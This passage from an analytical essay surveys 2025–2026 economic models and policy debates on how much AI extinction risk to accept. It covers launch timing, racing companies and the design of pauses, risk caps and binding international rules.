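How long that takes depends on γ, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also uses. Doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

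| γ | How long the planner runs the AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Americans are already past that point, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones made up both figures for illustration, and they show how sensitive the answer is to the yearly risk.

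Poorer people should accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption. If running the AI carries a 2% risk of extinction each year, the average American should refuse to run it, but she would do best to run it for more than five years and accept about a 10% chance of extinction.

In Jones's second model, AI carries a one-off extinction risk, as in Bostrom's simplest comparison, and the planner must adopt it now or never. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. "Unlimited wealth" means consumption becomes infinite immediately. The last two columns assume that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

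| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth is worth little when γ is 2 or more because wellbeing then has a ceiling. With γ at 2, Jones's measure of wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 now and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, reaching the ceiling would justify a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half the benefit anyway, which lowers the limit to one in 14, or 7.1%.

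The model puts no such ceiling on extra years of life. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, the longer life is worth a third more, which by itself justifies a 25% existential risk. Jones says lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", so the planner can compare them directly.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. For the case with unlimited wealth and γ at 2, Jones lowers the discount rate until the planner gives the far future almost full weight. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

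The 91% assumes that the choice is now or never, which helps explain why it seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. Under that assumption, refusing the gamble denies the longer lives to every future generation. A planner who could wait for a safer launch would lose those benefits only for the length of the wait. The figure also depends on a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die. With a fixed number of births instead, Jones gets a limit of 50%.

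Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, extends the simpler model to include ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI and pauses that make AI safer. Ordinary growth reduces the need for AI and, in the case where it matters most, shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. He finds it worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. This looks too pessimistic about pausing. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2%, the model as he describes it gives a gain of about 0.2% from a pause that lowers the risk to 0.9%. Some of his results for longer pauses were wrong. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind them, and pausing is worthwhile in more cases in the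 corrected version.

Houlden also mentions Trammell's objection to the ceiling on wellbeing. Unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because people have invented better medicines and machines. If AI leads to more such inventions, the ceiling could rise, and Jones's limits for γ of 2 or 3 would be too low.

### Who gains from an early date

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom says that the old and the sick have more reason than others to want an early launch, and so do the poor and the miserable, who have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

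Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that such *prioritarian* views favour a shorter wait. Suppose a society has equal numbers of 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds, with the death rates used earlier and the launch risk in the first table. If everyone's extra years count equally, the best wait is about four years. If the 70-year-olds' extra years count double, the best wait falls to about two and a half years, and the risk at launch rises from 13% to 15%.

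Bostrom argues that people in poor countries are not better able to wait for advanced AI, because being younger on average doesn't make up for their shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the average number of years people have left is much smaller, but people in rich countries still have more.

The argument depends on whether the worse off are people with few years left or people who have lived few years so far. The first measure gives priority to the old, and the second to the young, who want a later launch. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less time.

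The "full cup" view would lead to a much longer wait. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad for people, but living far beyond 70 does them little further good. With the same death rates, a 30-year-old can expect about 37.5 of the 40 years before she turns 70 without AI, and about 39.4 after a successful launch. If later years count for nothing, launching now beats never launching only if the risk is below 5%, compared with about 97% if all years count equally. If AI also made life twice as good, the 5% limit would rise to just over 50%.

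Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and AI might remove both. Even now, many old people want more time. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. His argument seems right for anyone who would be young again at 90, but it is weaker if AI cures diseases without reversing aging.

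### Objections to the calculation

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticised. If someone calls his paper reckless, Bostrom can say he only worked out what the person-affecting view implies. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later. He says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares.

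In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He argued that it might be one part of a more complex view, so its implications are worth working out. He also accepted that people may well quote the results without the qualifications. The paper says that its analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy.

This defends the method well but the presentation less well. The abstract opens with the unqualified claim that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, not Russian roulette, and mentions the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. The paper ends with advice to move quickly towards AGI, and busy officials will probably remember the analogy and the advice.

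Another objection is that even people who think only the living count should consider what living people want, and most want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandson's sake and he may want an earlier one for hers. But this leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, which Bostrom says belongs in the impersonal analysis he postponed.

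One critic in the discussion proposed a test case in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until they die. Nobody now alive would lose any years, yet practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if all possible future people count equally. They spend far more on present comforts than on the distant future, and often leave later generations with debts. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

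The critic is right on this point, and it changes the best launch date. If living people care as much about humanity's survival as about their own 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, a failed launch is twice as bad for them. With the assumptions in the second row of the first table, the best wait then rises from 11 years to about 18, and the risk at launch falls from 6% to 3%. This calculation still counts only people who already exist.

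Evidence on how much people care about humanity's survival is mixed. In a 2019 study, the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that people think humanity should prevent its own extinction. But most didn't see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

The same critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned like this. Each would have had grounds to gamble humanity's future on a very small chance of living forever, and one of those gambles would probably have ended in extinction. This is a serious objection to treating the person-affecting view as a complete guide, but it doesn't show that the deaths of living people should matter little, since a view that counts both present and future people would also reject those gambles.

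Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, an omission he calls shockingly elitist. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's analysis and still decide for himself. He also expects that the real decision won't come from a fully legitimate process, so he thinks it is more useful to ask how people might influence it.

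The reply shows that the analysis is compatible with consent, but it doesn't show that anyone may launch without consent. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including those who will die while waiting. This is a reason to let the public decide on both launch and delay rather than to exempt the launch from public approval.

### What people say they want

In 2025 surveys, most American respondents preferred caution to speed in developing AI. Gallup found in spring that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop AI that surpasses humans until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.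 Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

Gallup's question covered AI in general and included data security, so it is weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. The institute asked about superhuman AI directly, but it campaigns for slower development, and waiting for proof of safety sounds attractive when the question mentions no downside. Neither question gave a probability of extinction or offered a longer life in return for accepting one, so the answers can't confirm Haggstrom's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk for the chance to live to 1,000. Some people who want proof of safety first might answer differently if told that their parents would probably die before the proof came.

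## Rival developers and what a pause can guarantee

The calculations so far assume that people can choose the launch date, but Bostrom accepts that no one fully controls when advanced AI arrives, that different actors want different dates, and that trying to reach the best date could lead to a much worse one. Even if most of the public wants caution, a company that pauses may only change who builds it first. According to the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the usual answer to calls for a shutdown is that "if we don't build it, then they will".

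A company that gives that answer may want to keep going whatever its rivals do, in which case only outside force will stop it. Or it may want to stop, but only if its rivals stop too, in which case reassurance that they will might be enough.

In January 2026, the heads of two leading companies said they were in the second situation. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and use a model to explain the difficulty.

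### When a company would stop if its rival did

In the model, two companies develop a technology at the same speed. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The danger comes only from development, so it is a transition risk. It ends once both companies stop developing the technology, and they can keep earning from what they have already built.

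If one company has stopped, the other should continue as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. If another month of development would raise all its later profits by 2%, that month is worth a 1% chance of losing everything but not a 3% chance.

Early in the race, the gains outweigh the danger, so each company continues whatever the other does. Later, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where getting ahead of a stopped rival is no longer worth the danger. A company that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

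Competition still leads companies to push the technology to a more dangerous level. With the values from one of the paper's examples, a company whose rival never got started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43 per unit of time, while two evenly matched companies could continue until it reached 0.8. Both figures are based only on the companies' own profits, so even the lower one may be far more risk than humanity should accept.

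If a company can't immediately see that its rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while the other carries on, and the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, both companies may race forever, which makes disaster certain. But in a numerical example where a continuing race would bring disaster after one unit of time on average, racing forever is a possible outcome only if a stop goes unnoticed for more than 15 units on average. Companies that are sure of each other's rationality can apparently avoid an endless race even when detection is very slow.

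Distrust is much more harmful. Suppose each company suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops, and that detecting a stop takes two units of time on average. With the same numbers, they always race to disaster if each sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they might both stop at once or might race forever. If each puts the chance at 50%, two companies that are both willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

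These thresholds are low because the example assumes such a high hazard. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, racing forever remains possible until each company thinks there is a 38% chance that the other would stop.

Faster detection can even make a pause harder to reach. At about 8% trust, the companies in the original example could agree to stop together if detection took three units of time. If it took one unit, they would always race, because each would rather wait for proof that the other had stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes about half a unit. Faster detection backfires only within a narrow range of distrust, but this means better monitoring can't always substitute for confidence in the other side.

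The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a danger that continues after development stops, as interim risk would. A company then stops when the growth in its profits from advancing falls below the yearly increase in the hazard, divided by the sum of its discount rate and the present hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and the hazard rises by one percentage point a year. With a present hazard of 5%, the company stops once advancing adds less than 6.7% a year to its profits. With a present hazard of 20%, it continues until the gain falls below 3.3%, because it already expects a shorter future. This is a problem for anyone who plans to pause late, when interim risk is high, because companies would then be less willing to stop.

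### More competitors and adaptive limits

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models racing firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, and makes AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

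Mergers, controls on resources, devices that commit firms to restraint, and a cautious public developer can each help in some of the conditions studied. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the danger depending on whether the market is above the critical size. A subsidy that makes sense in one market could therefore be harmful in another.

A regulator also has to decide how fast companies may develop a technology while knowing less about it than they do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives from use of the technology and from the passage of time. Even if the company has private information and is more willing to take risks than society, the regulator does at least as well as if she had steered development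 herself with only her own information. No other policy can guarantee more in the worst case, and among the policies that match this guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one she would never have reason to replace later.

This is a strong argument for adjustable limits over fixed ones, but the model has a single company and no rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, since later AI models taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

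### The pacing proposals of 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing the leading American companies. The table lists the project's examples, as Gan describes them, and what a regulator would have to check.

| Option | Example | What a regulator would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody is training or improving models |
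| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies use their computing power |
| Older models for AI research | A nine-month lag | Which models the researchers use |
| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The cap is the most direct option and the hardest to check. It is also less strict than it sounds, because three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for a year would together create about a 30% chance of catastrophe.

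Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that slowing the growth of capabilities could add a year or two for safety work, including alignment, testing and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On that estimate, the leading country could slow down alone for the first year, but a second year would probably require its rival to slow down too.

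Gan's November analysis still treats these ideas as proposals. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced at the end of that month binds only Anthropic.

There was less basis for cooperation between governments. In June, Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. Ferguson saw little sign of an arms-control agreement between the two countries, and noted that the US government had resisted regulation by individual states and left the matter to Congress. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) treats the same rivalry as a strategic game, as earlier theorists did with nuclear weapons.

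### What a risk cap and a deadline require

The pacing proposals are meant to guarantee that the danger stays below some limit and that the delay is short enough to keep the lead over rivals. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research is.

His model splits the danger from AI into *state hazard*, which is interim risk per month, and *step hazard*, which comes with each gain in capability. The total monthly hazard is

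(state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard. Slowing down without learning anything therefore adds to the total danger.

The example covers the 18 months of development described earlier, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan caps the total hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, so development takes at most 30 months.

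Operating the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make catastrophe 94% likely within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.

That fits within 30 months, but if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline. Even 57% would not be enough, because the company would have to give all its computing power to safety and could never develop the final model.

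Gan therefore constructs a plan that leaves room for development. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and does only safety research. It then follows the original development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the same development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Customers get nothing until development finishes in month 30.

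The table shows what the regulator could promise at different levels of productivity.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the scenario | Can a regulator promise both the cap and the deadline? | Services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes, with the 12-month plan | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes, with a cheaper plan | 4.1% | 8% |

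The cheaper plan has only 7.5 months of pure safety research and then serves customers during development. It still costs about half the value of the first two years' services. The five-year losses look small because growing computing power makes the later years count for much more. If research were as productive as the scenario assumes, the 12-month plan would reduce the risk to 2%.

A fall from 75% to 8% would be well worth giving up 13% of five years' services, but nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether that trade is possible.

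### How far to trust the example

Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats the regulation as a year's pause and calculates that a month of research, with the usual 5% of computing power, removes 8.3% of all later hazard, or about 64% over a year.

The earlier examples assumed that safety research lowers the launch risk by 10% a year. At that rate, even with all computing power devoted to safety, the 57-fold reduction would take about 14 years instead of 17 months. The two rates measure slightly different things, but a difference this large could make a feasible promise hopeless.

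The 75% risk is also much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the cap stayed the same, the final hazard would have to fall only about fourfold, which would take a little over six months at the scenario's rate. Someone less worried about AI can therefore believe a strict cap would require only a short delay.

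The 12-month plan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models fully protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped applying as models advanced, the plan would fail even at the assumed productivity. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late. If safety research also became three times as productive by the end of development, the best time to start a year's pause would move from the beginning to month 9. Waiting until then would lower the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

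A late pause also has to begin before the danger passes the cap, which happens in month 13 if development continues at full speed. A year's pause won't be enough to keep the promise if companies then return to using 5% of their computing power for safety. On the scenario's assumptions, keeping the promise would then require a 17-month pause, five months longer than the deadline allows.

Rules that fix how companies use computing power are easier to check than a risk cap, and their effect on dates is predictable, but their effect on risk isn't. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8. A cap limits the hazard but makes the length of the delay unpredictable. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, keeping the hazard below the cap takes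 25 months of delay instead of 12.

Gan compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe in all of them, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moves researchers' computing power to safety lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The cap achieves the largest reduction, 74 points, under some assumptions, but raises the risk by 24 points under others. It delays development most towards the end, when operating the existing models is already dangerous. Requiring more safety research early looks safer for a regulator who doesn't know how that research works.

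The rival never acts in Gan's model. The 12-month deadline stands in for it, and every company obeys the rules.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares pauses according to who imposes them.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent | Too short to achieve much |
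| One government stops its own companies | A political decision, or foreign competition | Covers all domestic companies | Development moves abroad or into the military |
| Governments agree on a ban | Another agreement, or cheating | Can last long enough for slow research | Becomes permanent or requires oppressive enforcement |

A pause by the leader avoids most of the problems on Bostrom's list, and if the evidence of danger is strong, the competitor that catches up might agree to stop too. But Bostrom thinks present leads are a few months at most, and it isn't clear who is ahead. If safety research lowers a 20% launch risk by 10% a year, using a three-month lead reduces it only to 19.5%. At the 70% yearly rate that Bostrom imagines just after AGI-capable systems appear, the same three months would reduce it to 14.8%. A company that wants to use its lead well should therefore save it for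 that stage.

A national moratorium can last longer, but its effects depend on politics. Bostrom fears badly designed rules that add paperwork and delay useful products without reducing the real danger. The national security exemption discussed earlier is another risk. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

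A government could instead allow advanced AI once it meets set safety standards. Bostrom considers this better in theory than a ban, but doubts that anyone could write precise enough criteria. Gan's cap has the same weakness, since someone has to judge whether a system's monthly risk is 1% or 5%.

An international ban that covers every country and has real inspections leaves less room for secret military projects. But Bostrom thinks tight enforcement might lead towards global totalitarianism, while loose enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes.

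Campaigning for a pause can do harm even if no pause follows. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe comes, they may trust the next warning less. Emphasising how powerful AI is could intensify competition between countries. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might close ranks and push safety researchers aside. But Bostrom also says a failed campaign could bring more money for safety research, as a compromise.

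### The case for binding rules

Bostrom calls these failures "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Several could happen without a pause, and only the risk that a pause adds counts against it. Governments already have military reasons to develop AI, and the United States and China are already competing.

Many of the other failures, such as exemptions and undetected cheating, come from rules that are too weak. Stronger rules would reduce these failures but make it more likely that the ban becomes permanent or that the enforcers abuse their power. The listed failures are therefore not equally likely under every pause, but no single design avoids them all.

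The strongest reason for binding rules is that voluntary restraint can fail even when everyone wants to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, willing companies race because they can't see each other stop or don't trust each other to. A law with inspectors could address both problems. If Hassabis and Amodei both meant what they said in January, the law would give each of them grounds to expect that the other would stop, and it wouldn't have to force either to do something he opposes.

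Binding rules can also make longer pauses possible, and longer pauses can justify a greater risk of failure. Suppose the leading developer would launch at a 20% risk, safety research lowers that risk by a tenth each year, and a less careful rival would launch at 30% if it got there first. A one-year national pause cuts the leader's risk to 18%, so it is worthwhile only if it gives the rival less than about a 17% chance of winning. A ten-year international halt cuts the risk to 7%, so it would be worthwhile even with a 50% chance that cheating let the rival win. This calculation leaves out the small background hazard and the chance that the halt never ends. A ten-year agreement is also much more likely to break down than a one-year pause, but it can be worthwhile despite a higher chance of failure.

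Enforcing a pause is at least conceivable. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect large concentrations of computing power and distinguish training a model from running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A rule against large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a minimum level of safety spending, and much easier than a limit on risk.

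Bostrom describes an agreement of this kind. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous systems approached, neither would have a lead to use up. The two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. The fixed period would make a permanent ban less likely, and the inspections would give each side evidence that the other had stopped. Smaller secret projects and improvements in algorithms could continue, so the agreement would become less reliable the longer it lasted.
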